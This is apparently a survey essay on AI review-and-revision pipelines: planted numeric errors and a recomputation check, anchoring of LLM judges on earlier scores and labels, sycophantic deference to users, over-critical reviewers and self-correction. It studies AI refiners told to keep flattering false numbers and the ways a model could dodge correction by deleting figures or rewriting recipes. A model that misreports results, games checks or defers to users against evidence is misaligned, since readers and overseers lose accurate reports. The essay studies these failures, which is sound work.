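With automatic feedback, the refiner deleted the one planted number that it did not correct.

Offering the check as a tool made almost no difference. In that arm, the prompt explained the rules and gave the refiner a command for running the check, but the check ran only if the refiner used the command. The random refusals tested whether an interruption alone would make the refiner more careful. They blocked edits to numbers about as often as the real check did and gave a general reminder that numbers must follow from the data. They removed few errors, so most of the automatic arms' success must come from identifying the wrong number and supplying the right one.

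The final audit came close. Opus recalculated the numbers in the finished paper and sent its objections to the refiner for a second session, which required another long run by a large model. The audit may also have caused some damage, because the refiner changed 14 numbers that their recipes had supported, 13 of them because of one disputed count in a single paper.

Feedback worked as well as blocking and took fewer than half as many turns. As a side effect, the refiner added about 13 new numbers per paper instead of 31. Asking for a recipe seems to discourage new analysis, and this happened even when the rules appeared only in the prompt.

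The reviewer's scores did not reflect how many errors remained. A fresh Sonnet review gave the papers the same average score, 27.0, both with no check, when about three errors per paper remained, and with automatic feedback, when none did.

Haiku and Opus did better than Sonnet when offered the tool. Haiku left 0.83 errors per paper and Opus left none, although each took more than five times as many turns as Sonnet and the Opus test covered only eight papers. Nguyen and Bagci did not test these two models without the tool, so it is unclear how much it helped. With automatic feedback, neither model left any errors.

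### An order to keep the results

One extension of the experiment comes close to testing an instruction to preserve earlier conclusions. Nguyen and Bagci added a note from the paper's lead author to the refiner's prompt. In it, the lead author explained that the headline results would get the paper accepted and told the refiner not to weaken them, and to keep every number about the authors' own method "at least as favorable as it is in the current draft". Each flattering error had made one of those numbers too good, so the refiner could not correct the error without disobeying the note.

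| Flattering errors corrected, of 96 | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Check offered as a tool | 54 | 53 |
| Automatic feedback | 96 | 96 |
| Automatic blocking | 96 | 96 |

With automatic feedback, Sonnet corrected every flattering error despite the note. It could have avoided openly disobeying the note by deleting the numbers or rewriting the recipes to produce the wrong values, but it did neither in any session.

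These results contradict the strong claim that an instruction to preserve conclusions will entrench any error behind them. The theoretical case depended on full obedience, but here the refiner repaired every flattering error that the program reported. The results with the optional tool also count against the claim, because Sonnet corrected almost exactly as many flattering errors with the note as without it, even though it received no automatic messages about specific errors.

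The experiment doesn't show why the refiner disobeyed. Nguyen and Bagci attribute this to a recalculated value outweighing an instruction to keep the result. But the program's message also contains an instruction to change the number if the recipe is right. That instruction arrives after the note and refers to a specific number, so Sonnet may have followed it because it was newer and more precise. Sending the value without any instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

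Also, no arm included the note without the check. Even when the check was optional, the prompt required every new or changed number to come from raw data, which conflicts with an order to keep false results. The refiner in the clinic example has only the preserve instruction, and how Sonnet would behave in that position is unknown.

The wording of the instruction may also matter. Once the refiner has evidence that a number is wrong, the lead author's note amounts to a request to publish a false result, which a model trained to be honest may resist. A model might more readily follow "Keep the conclusions and tone unchanged" because it sounds like ordinary copy-editing, although Nguyen and Bagci did not test this.

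The study is also narrow. All the refiners were Claude 5.5 models running in the same software, and only Sonnet received the note. The instruction was a short passage in a prompt, and a model that learned during training to protect a result could be much harder to correct.

Finally, the researchers tracked whether the numbers changed, but not whether the refiner also revised the claims that depended on them. PaperAnchor would not flag the clinic report's recommendation, because it can't be calculated from the waiting-time table.

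### Errors that recomputation misses

Every planted error involved a number that already had a working recipe, which is the easiest case for PaperAnchor. To study mistakes that models make on their own, Nguyen and Bagci had Haiku and Sonnet revise drafts from ten research projects. The models added or changed 1,192 numbers, and two separate AI audits judged about 4% of a random sample of 300 to be wrong. The researchers confirmed 32 unplanted errors in the finished drafts. About half had already been in the starting draft, and the refiner repeated them without being told to keep them.

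Team members also recalculated 122 of the sampled numbers by hand and found 16 errors. Rerunning the recipes caught 14 of them. It missed the other two because the recipes measured something slightly different from what the text described. For example, one paper reported 14 data series and the recipe also counted 14, but two were variants of series already on the list, so the true number was 12.

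An audit by Opus caught 12 of the 16 errors, and the two methods together caught them all. Searching the project's stored results for each printed number caught only three, because a large project contains so many values that almost any number will match one of them. When Nguyen and Bagci changed every decimal number in the papers from the ten projects, 91% of the altered numbers still had a plausible match.

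*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found 53 numbers that the evidence did not support. Of these, 47 were real values from the agent's files that the papers had mislabeled. Some papers gave a baseline model's result as the new model's, and others gave the result of a single run as an average. PaperAnchor would catch such a mistake if the recipe used the correct data, but not if the model made the same mix-up in the recipe.

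A recipe can also mislead an auditor that sees it. In an early audit, Sonnet could read the recipes while it checked the numbers. A later audit without the recipes disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors Sonnet had reported. In about ten of those cases, Sonnet had followed a recipe that calculated the wrong quantity. Nguyen and Bagci concluded that audits should be blind.

### Errors that return through other documents

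Correcting a draft may not be enough if other documents in the pipeline still contain the error. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) studied how false claims persist when AI-written articles become source material for new ones. Liu created false versions of twelve facts by changing one detail in each. One false version moved a NASA briefing about Mars from Washington to Houston.

Four models wrote short articles from collections of source material. Each collection included six items with the false version and two with the true one. After two rounds, Liu split the experiment into two branches. Writers in one branch also received the previous round's articles, while writers in the other received more of the original source material instead.

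By the fifth round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles in the branch that reused earlier articles and in 85 of 96 in the other, a difference of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 13.5). Fewer articles endorsed the claim in the branch with reuse (14, compared with 22), but that difference could be due to chance.

The NASA example shows how a claim can still spread when articles no longer endorse it. With reuse, all eight final articles mentioned Houston without rejecting it, and none endorsed it. Without reuse, six mentioned it without rejecting it and two endorsed it. The articles often attributed the Houston claim to other people. In a pipeline, a refiner that changes "waits fell by 41%" to "the draft reports a 41% fall" makes the sentence more cautious, but the next model can still pick up the wrong figure.

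Liu also tried removing the false details from earlier articles. In one, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". A new article based on the edited version still named Houston, because Houston also appeared in the other source material. Across the twelve facts, the edits made almost no difference. The false claim appeared without a rejection in 35 of 48 articles before the edits and 36 of 48 after them. In a second run, the count was 36 both before and after. In a review pipeline, an old summary or a reviewer's comment could restore a deleted figure in the same way.

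Liu's writers had to write an article from the material, with no instruction to check it, and false accounts outnumbered true ones three to one. The high overall rate of false claims is therefore a poor guide to how review pipelines behave. The difference between the branches is more relevant because both received the same balance of outside sources.

### Human editors and AI drafts

People also leave errors in drafts when nobody has told them to preserve anything. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, asked 30 beginners to prepare audio descriptions, which explain what happens in a video to blind and low-vision audiences. Some of the work started from an AI draft. In an origami tutorial, one draft included the instruction to "turn the paper 45 degrees", but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. In a neuroscience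 lesson, two of 15 editors revised a sentence that put a circle in the wrong part of a neuron.

Nobody described the origami video from scratch, so there is no way to tell how many people would have given the right angle without a draft. A cooking video allows a better comparison. Both of its AI drafts left out an instruction, clearly visible on screen, to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Of the 16 participants who worked without a draft, 14 included the instruction. Five of the eight who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the worse draft did, and that draft needed many other corrections. These groups are small, but the result suggests that a draft can distract people from details they would otherwise have included.

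The participants still had a good reason to use the drafts. On the easier videos, editing the better AI draft took about 14 minutes on average, while writing a description from scratch took 38 minutes.

Experienced editors may be better at catching errors in their own field. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians used AI drafts to write discharge notes. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five physicians removed the false information, and the least experienced one left it in. This was the only invented treatment among the 50 drafts, so the study offers just one example.

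## Experiments that show the reviewer an earlier score, label or opinion

The models that reviewed papers with planted errors saw only the papers, but in many pipelines the reviewer also sees an earlier stage's assessment of the work. For example, a program that sends a failed draft back for revision may leave the old score in the prompt for reviewing the new version. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a leftover score changes the next one.

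### A random score from an earlier attempt

Researchers at the messaging company Infobip asked GPT-5.2 to write 20 competent but unexceptional texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight judge models scored every text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

Each judge scored the same text under three versions of the prompt. The plain version contained the task, the text and the scoring guide. Another version added a notice that the text was a revision. The full version also added an attempt number and a score that it presented as the real result of an earlier attempt. In fact, a program drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was always a failing score and was unrelated to the text's quality.

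The judges scored each text 100 times under each prompt at four temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model picks its tokens). Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the full version of the prompt with the plain one.

| Judge | Released | Change in score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
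| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | September 2024 | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The 95% confidence interval for the change in score is entirely below zero for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. Claude's interval is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25, because the effect varied a lot from text to text. Llama 3.2 3B's scores changed the most relative to their spread, by 0.71 standard deviations.

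All of these judges are more than a year old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. But the results give little sign that better models are immune. The two largest shifts came from Claude and GPT-4.1, although among the three Llama models the smallest moved most.

The average drop in scores also varied by type of work, from 0.34 for factual answers, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing to only 0.05 for code review. A judge may be able to check a code review more directly than a story and so rely less on someone else's opinion, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test that explanation.

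The earlier scores were all low, so the experiment shows reviewers marking down decent work. It doesn't measure how strongly a high earlier score discourages reviewers from marking down a bad draft, which is the problem in a pipeline that lets errors through.

### Presence or size

Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one creative-writing text with earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Without metadata, the model gave the digit 5 a probability of 93% and the digit 4 a probability of 7%. With any of the four scores in the prompt, the probability of the digit 4 rose to practically 100%. If the model had treated the earlier score as evidence, a 1.0 should have lowered its rating more than a 3.9. The average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 with the revision notice alone and to 4.36 with the full metadata.

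That pattern suggests that the presence of a score mattered more than its size, but it did not hold in general. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models barely reacted. GPT-4.1 behaved differently on another text, a summary about relativity, where its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. At that rate, an earlier score of 1.0 would lower the new score from about 4.2 to 3.4, while an earlier score of 3.9 would hardly change it.

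The earlier score also may not explain the whole effect, because the full prompt included an attempt number that the revision notice lacked, and "attempt 4" might make a judge suspicious by itself. Adding an irrelevant number to the prompt would have helped separate these causes.

### An old label on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested labels instead of scores, using 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, Llama 3 8B, had labelled about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 reviewed all 441 messages.

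The classifier had mislabeled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them (21.62%) when it didn't see the old label and 25 (11.26%) when it did. It corrected 51 when it saw only the revision notice, so the notice alone made no real difference.

The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly. For these, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false "old label", chosen at random from the two wrong ones. Its accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. Of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without the false label, it changed 17 (10.18%) to the false label it was shown. In the terms used for revisions, showing an earlier label both prevented repairs and caused damage.

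Developers often try to fix such problems by adding a sentence to the prompt. The researchers tried two such additions with GPT-4.1. One was an instruction to reason step by step through each criterion before deciding, and the other was a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notices.

| | No addition | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity summary: change in score from metadata | −0.43 | −0.63 | −0.46 |
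| Wrongly labelled messages: corrected, old label hidden | 21.62% | 36.94% | 29.73% |
| Wrongly labelled messages: corrected, old label shown | 11.26% | 22.52% | 22.52% |
| Correctly labelled messages: accuracy, no label shown | 76.26% | 68.04% | 74.43% |
| Correctly labelled messages: accuracy, false label shown | 68.49% | 62.56% | 74.43% |

Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the influence of the earlier verdict in any of these tests, and it made the shift larger on the summary. It led GPT-4.1 to correct more of the classifier's mistakes, but it also made the model less accurate on the messages the classifier had got right.

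The warning stopped the false labels from lowering accuracy, but it left the shift in the summary's score about as large as before. It did stop GPT-4.1 from responding to the size of the earlier score, so the model marked the summary down by roughly the same amount whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Leaving the metadata out of the prompt avoids the problem without relying on the model to ignore it.

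### When the earlier answer is the model's own

In some pipelines the drafter is also the refiner, so it sees its own earlier verdict. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this case with two-option questions about the latitude of cities. A model first chose an answer. A second prompt then either displayed that answer or replaced it with "xx", and offered advice from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. Because the adviser was fictitious, the researchers could choose its answer and stated accuracy.

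Their main results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that Google released in March 2025. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Showing the first answer gave the model no new information but raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points.

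The same model gave way easily to opposition. When its answer was hidden and the advice opposed it, it switched 85.0% of the time. To judge whether that was too much, Kumaran and colleagues calculated what an ideal reasoner would do. If the model's confidence in its answer is *p* and an adviser with accuracy *q* picks the other option, the new confidence should be

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

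For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should drop to 63% and it should keep its answer. Under this rule, a model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. But when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed, Gemma usually switched unless it was more than 96% confident. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than chance and should have no influence, but Gemma still usually switched unless it was more than 77% confident.

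On average, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have. In the example above, that would take its confidence from 80% to about 37%. Supporting advice had close to the correct effect, at 1.1 times the ideal.

The same model can be both stubborn and easily swayed because seeing its own earlier answer raises its confidence too much, while seeing opposing advice lowers it too much. Its behaviour therefore depends on which of these the prompt contains. When Gemma saw both, it switched answers 39.2% of the time and ended up only slightly overconfident, because the two large errors nearly cancelled out. A developer who tested only that case would think the model weighed advice well.

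Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model kept its earlier answers simply because it copied the visible text. They gave it a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers, so it was still using the question. But it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, even though it could do the task perfectly.

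Another possible explanation was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt. The bias was about as strong as before: the model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when that answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. This suggests that giving the drafter of the clinic report its source table again may not be enough to make it reconsider the 41%.

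The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model. Gemma then changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a related effect in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. A refiner may therefore be more willing to change a draft presented as someone else's work than one that appears earlier in the conversation as its own. This does not protect it from every earlier verdict, since the random scores in the Infobip experiment influenced most of the judges without being presented as their own.

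GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their visible answers, and GPT-4o overreacted to opposition in the same way. These models date from 2024. The questions had two or four fixed options, whereas a reviewer of a long report has more to weigh and can compromise in more ways.

### A user's stated view

The reviewer may also see a person's opinion, such as when a manager adds "I'm confident in these figures" to a request. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured how much such opinions change the responses of 18 models. They generated 32 prompts for each of 349 claims about the world, some written as if by a believer and others as if by a sceptic. Other models then estimated, as a probability, how strongly each prompt and each response supported the claim. The researchers removed prompts that supplied new evidence.

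The Pander Score is the slope of the response's log odds against the prompt's, multiplied by 100. If a user's apparent belief goes from 50% to 90%, a model that started at 50% would move to about 61% with a score of 20 and about 82% with a score of 70.

Some prompts asked a question, while others assigned a task that took the claim for granted. Botas and colleagues counted the tasks only when the truth clearly mattered, such as when a doctor says that a patient is at no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. The table shows six of the leading models of August 2026.

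| Model | Score in conversation | Score under instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models deferred more under instructions. A refiner's prompt is an instruction, so the right-hand column is more relevant to a pipeline. In one example, a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected figure. Ideally, the clinic's refiner would correct the 41% in the same way, although the models in this study could use general knowledge and the clinic's waiting times exist only in its own table.

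The ranking of the models is more reliable than the scores. Every model's score under instructions was 6 to 34 points higher when GPT-5.4-mini alone estimated the probabilities than when Gemini 3 Flash did. A low score also does not guarantee good judgment, because a model that never changed its assessment, even when given good evidence, would score zero.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models accept an opposing answer more often when a user raises it as a follow-up than when they see both answers side by side. Yao and colleagues measured a similar difference in small open models. The sentence "I think the answer is X" moved the post-trained models to a wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. Several of these models gave up their most confident answers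 almost as readily as their least confident ones.

Gemma, by contrast, usually kept its visible answer when given opposing advice. This may be partly because the advice came from another language model, while the objection in Yao and colleagues' test came from the user. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for separating sycophancy from rational updating, also found that a user's belief moves models more than a third party's does. Pipeline software often delivers one agent's comments to another as a user message, which could give a reviewer's mistaken objection too much authority. Putting the draft and the objection side by side in one message would probably reduce that risk.

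Deference is harder to detect when nobody knows the right answer, as with many recommendations. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for it by describing personal conflicts from each side in turn. On average, 11 models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. A developer could similarly give a reviewer two versions of the clinic report with the same evidence, one recommending five more clinics and the other recommending none. If the reviewer approves both, it is not assessing whether the evidence supports the recommendation.

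### Reviewers that criticise too much

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Furtmann and Gerard, 2026) found almost no deference in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The experiment gave them 20 descriptions of clinical research methods. Ten contained one major flaw, and the other ten were the same descriptions with the flaw corrected. The experiment also varied the reader's stated expertise and the wording of the request, which sometimes included pressure from an authority or a confident user. The models endorsed a flawed method in 3 of 2,100 responses.

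The models were much worse at recognising sound methods. Anthropic's model recommended major revision of the corrected descriptions in 14.5% of responses, and OpenAI's in 48.8%. Authority pressure and user confidence seemed to make the models more critical of sound work, although the wording of the request had no statistically significant effect overall.

In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are wrong, suppose a reviewer rejects every wrong draft and 48.8% of the right ones. It would reject about 590 drafts, and about a third of them would be wrong. If it rejected only 14.5% of the right ones, it would reject 316 drafts, and nearly two thirds of them would be wrong.

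Furtmann and Gerard counted any verdict short of endorsement as a success on the flawed descriptions, so a model could score well by asking for changes to nearly everything without finding the flaw. They also asked their models directly to judge the methods, whereas the models in the Pander Score experiment were answering a question or carrying out a task and had not been asked to review the claim. A pipeline stage whose only job is to assess the draft may defer less but wrongly reject more drafts.

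### Proposals that someone has already rejected

An error can still influence a model's answer after it has been rejected. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested what happens when a user suggests a change and then decides against it. In one example, a user asks for the cost of a purchase that includes four bags, proposes two bags instead, and then returns to four. The right answer is still $300, but a model that keeps using the rejected number answers $150.

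The researchers built 414 multi-message tasks of this kind from mathematics, programming, database queries and software commands, and tested eight models on them, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Average accuracy was 55.43% with no proposal and 47.37% after a rejected one, a drop of 8.06 percentage points. Adding two harmless clarifications instead of a rejected proposal lowered accuracy by 4.43 points, so roughly half of the drop came from the longer conversation.

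Rejected proposals appear to cause some of the new errors that follow a rejection. Across ten models, 59.63% of these errors contained the rejected content. Repeated rejections lowered accuracy further. In a test on four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 20.77 points, while four rounds of clarification lowered it by 8.13.

A refiner that receives the full discussion of a draft is in a similar position. If the discussion includes "the draft said 41%, but this is wrong", the refiner has to work out that 41% no longer applies. In Liu's article-writing experiment, false details also came back through other documents, but nobody had clearly rejected them.

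When Chen and colleagues put the whole task, the proposal and the rejection into a single message, only some of the models performed well. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost no more than two points in any of the four subjects, but GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 83% on programming, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B fell from 86% to 50% on database queries. A developer can go further by leaving out the history and sending the refiner only a statement of what currently applies.

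Chen and colleagues also trained four smaller models to respond to the full conversation as a copy of the same model would respond to the clean statement. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 51%. After a rejected proposal, however, the trained models and models with ordinary fine-tuning both scored about 39%.

### When an earlier verdict deserves weight

Unlike random scores, real verdicts usually contain some information. If an earlier reviewer is right 70% of the time, a later reviewer that ignores its verdict is wasting evidence. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which earlier scores helped human raters whose individual judgments were noisy. The judges in their own experiment had no way of knowing that the scores were random, so marking a text down slightly was not unreasonable, and some of what looks like anchoring may be sensible caution.

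The message test shows that this objection matters in practice. GPT-4.1 made 23 fewer corrections when it saw the classifier's wrong labels. In actual use, it would also have seen the classifier's correct labels, which the experiment replaced with false ones. Without any label, GPT-4.1 got 52 of the 219 correctly labelled messages wrong. If seeing the correct labels had led it to fix more than 23 of those 52 errors without making new ones, showing the labels would have raised its overall accuracy.

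Models do not weigh earlier verdicts as a rational reviewer would. On the creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 did not distinguish an earlier score of 1.0 from one of 3.9. In the models Yao and colleagues tested, the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which gives no evidence about whether B is right, moved the answer at least half as far as a professor's claim that B was correct.

Models give more weight to sources described as reliable, which is reasonable if the description is true. But *Who Do LLMs Trust?* reports that four models followed answers more when they were labelled as coming from human experts than from other language models, even when the expert answers were wrong.

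Deference can also improve a result by accident. Some models tested in BASIL changed their beliefs too little in response to evidence, and pressure from a user sometimes brought their estimates closer to the correct probability. Such a model would probably shift its estimate just as readily when the user was wrong.

A pipeline can use an earlier verdict without showing it to the reviewer. The reviewer judges the draft blind, and a program then combines the two verdicts. Suppose a blind reviewer gives the clinic's 41% figure a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4, and an earlier reviewer with 70% accuracy has approved it. The approval multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, which raises the chance to about 37%. This weights the approval by the earlier reviewer's accuracy, but the 41% figure still needs checking.

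This calculation requires a measurement of the earlier reviewer's accuracy and assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. Hiding the earlier verdict does not guarantee independence. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label as the classifier on 146 of the 222 messages that the classifier got wrong, without having seen the classifier's label.

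## Experiments on review followed by revision

A reviewer's verdict improves the final text only if a refiner acts on it and writes a better version. In the earliest experiments on revision, a single model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it.

### The dispute over self-correction

Two papers from 2023 seemed to disagree about whether review followed by revision improves a model's output. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's models of the time up to four rounds of feedback and revision, keeping every earlier draft and comment in the prompt. Scores rose by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. In dialogue writing, the preference score for GPT-4's replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%.

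*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite on questions with one right answer. After two rounds of self-correction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school maths problems, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The size of the drop depended heavily on the model. Given the same neutral prompt, which said that the answer could be correct or incorrect, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90.0% on the maths problems, while Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

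Earlier papers had reported gains on the same questions, but their software used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was correct, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. In the accuracy formula, the answer key acted as a perfect reviewer. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions, but guessing could account for most of that rise. Each question has five options, so a model that is told its answer is wrong and guesses among the remaining options, up to twice, will fix half of its mistakes on average, which would raise its accuracy to 87.9%.

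The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. In *Self-Refine*, maths scores rose by 0.2 points at most, and ChatGPT's feedback on its maths solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The large gains came on tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as writing a sentence that includes 20 to 30 given concepts. The model can add a missing concept in a second pass without any new information. Huang and colleagues traced some of the gain on that task to a weak first prompt. When they moved the instructions from the feedback stage into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

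All of these models are obsolete, but the underlying question is still relevant. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, describes the hypothesis behind much of this research, that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. Even if that is true, a pipeline also needs a refiner that can correct an error once it has been recognised.

### One drafter and three reviewers

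Tanveer measured these steps separately. The drafter, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three reviewers then read the same 100 solutions: a fresh copy of the drafter, the mid-tier model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself. Each reviewer saw the problem and the solution but not the answer key, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a critique. After a rejection, the drafter also served as the refiner: it received its solution and the critique and revised once. Because the drafts were identical, luck in drafting cannot explain the differences between reviewers.

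| Reviewer | Wrong drafts rejected, of 48 | Right drafts rejected, of 52 | Repaired | Damaged | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Same model as the drafter | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The counts fit directly into the accuracy formula, *A* = *a*(1 − *fh*) + (1 − *a*)*rg*. For self-review:

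*A* = 0.52 × (1 − 18/52 × 3/18) + 0.48 × (41/48 × 9/41) = 0.49 + 0.09 = 58%

For gpt-oss-20b:

*A* = 0.52 × (1 − 1/52 × 0) + 0.48 × (27/48 × 12/27) = 0.52 + 0.12 = 64%

The formula necessarily reproduces these totals because its rates come from the same 100 problems, but it can also be used to estimate what would happen with better drafts. Self-review corrected 18.75% of the wrong drafts and spoiled 5.8% of the right ones, a ratio of 3.25. If those rates stayed the same, self-review would lower accuracy once more than about 76% of the drafts were right. The data give no such limit for gpt-oss-20b because it spoiled none of the right drafts. But there were only 52 right drafts, so a true spoiling rate of up to about 6% could also have produced that result.

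The 12-point gain from review by gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant (p = 0.0005), but the 6-point gain from self-review (p = 0.146) and the gap between the two reviewers (p = 0.238) are not. Tanveer attributes the differences to the reviewers' capability, but gpt-oss-20b also comes from a different developer than the drafter. Because each condition used only one model, the experiment cannot show whether gpt-oss-20b helped more because it is more capable or because it misses different errors than the drafter does.

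Limits on the free service that Tanveer used also affected the results. Reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. In addition, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews broke off early and were counted as acceptances, so the model's real recall is probably higher than the 56% in the table.

Llama accepted 98 of the 100 solutions and changed no final answers. Adding review doubled the pipeline's token use. In one case, Llama approved an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133, and its review mostly restated the solution in fluent prose.

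### Critiques that the drafter ignored

Self-review caught 85% of the wrong drafts, more than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct ones. Some of its objections were made up. In one problem, the drafter had correctly counted 17 circles, but the reviewer used a theorem about nine points on a circle to argue that the count had to be smaller, and the drafter changed its answer to 7.

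The drafter kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. The three answers it changed all became wrong, which was inevitable because each problem has only one right number. If the drafter had changed its answer after all 18, accuracy after self-review would have been 43%, well below the accuracy without any review.

Tanveer concludes that revision inertia made a poor reviewer look safe. A developer who saw only three damaged answers in 100 might assume the reviewer rarely made false objections, when it had rejected more than a third of the correct drafts.

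The drafter kept its wrong answer after nine of the 41 justified rejections (22%), compared with 83% of the false rejections, where its answer was correct. It was therefore filtering out false rejections to some extent. Tanveer describes the drafter as ignoring the critiques, but it may instead have solved the problem again and reached the same result, which is more likely when the first answer was right. A condition in which the drafter revised without a critique would help distinguish the two explanations.

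Whether the drafter keeps or changes a rejected answer is also useful information, and a pipeline can record it without an answer key. A changed answer is weak evidence that the review worked, since the new answer was right in 9 of 35 cases. When the drafter kept the rejected answer, that answer was right in 15 of 24 cases.

Of the drafts that self-review accepted, 83% were right, compared with 71% of those that gpt-oss-20b accepted. But 27 of gpt-oss-20b's 28 rejections were of wrong drafts, compared with 41 of 59 for self-review. Someone who wants to know which answers to use without checking might therefore prefer self-review, which is stricter, while an automatic revision step works better with gpt-oss-20b, whose objections are more often justified.

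### Errors in the model's own text

Self-review's high recall seems inconsistent with the finding that models stand by their own answers. The way the error reaches the model may explain this. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. One such error was "The answer is 3" after a question about 1 + 1.

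The blind spot is the share of the model's correcting ability that disappears when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A small version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 90.6% of simple errors in the user's message but only 46.2% of those in its own reply. This relative drop of 49% is its "blind spot". Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. These models could fix the errors but usually continued from them when they appeared in their own replies.

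Models trained to reason at length had small blind spots or none. Their training examples contain many corrections introduced by words such as "wait" and "however", which are rare in ordinary training examples. Without further training, adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot of the ordinary models by 89.3%. Tsui also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%.

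A pipeline gets part of this benefit automatically when it gives a draft to a reviewer as new input. In Tanveer's experiment, the reviewing copy read the draft as material to assess, which is closer to Tsui's condition where the error was in the user's message. The copy objected readily but had trouble objecting to the right things.

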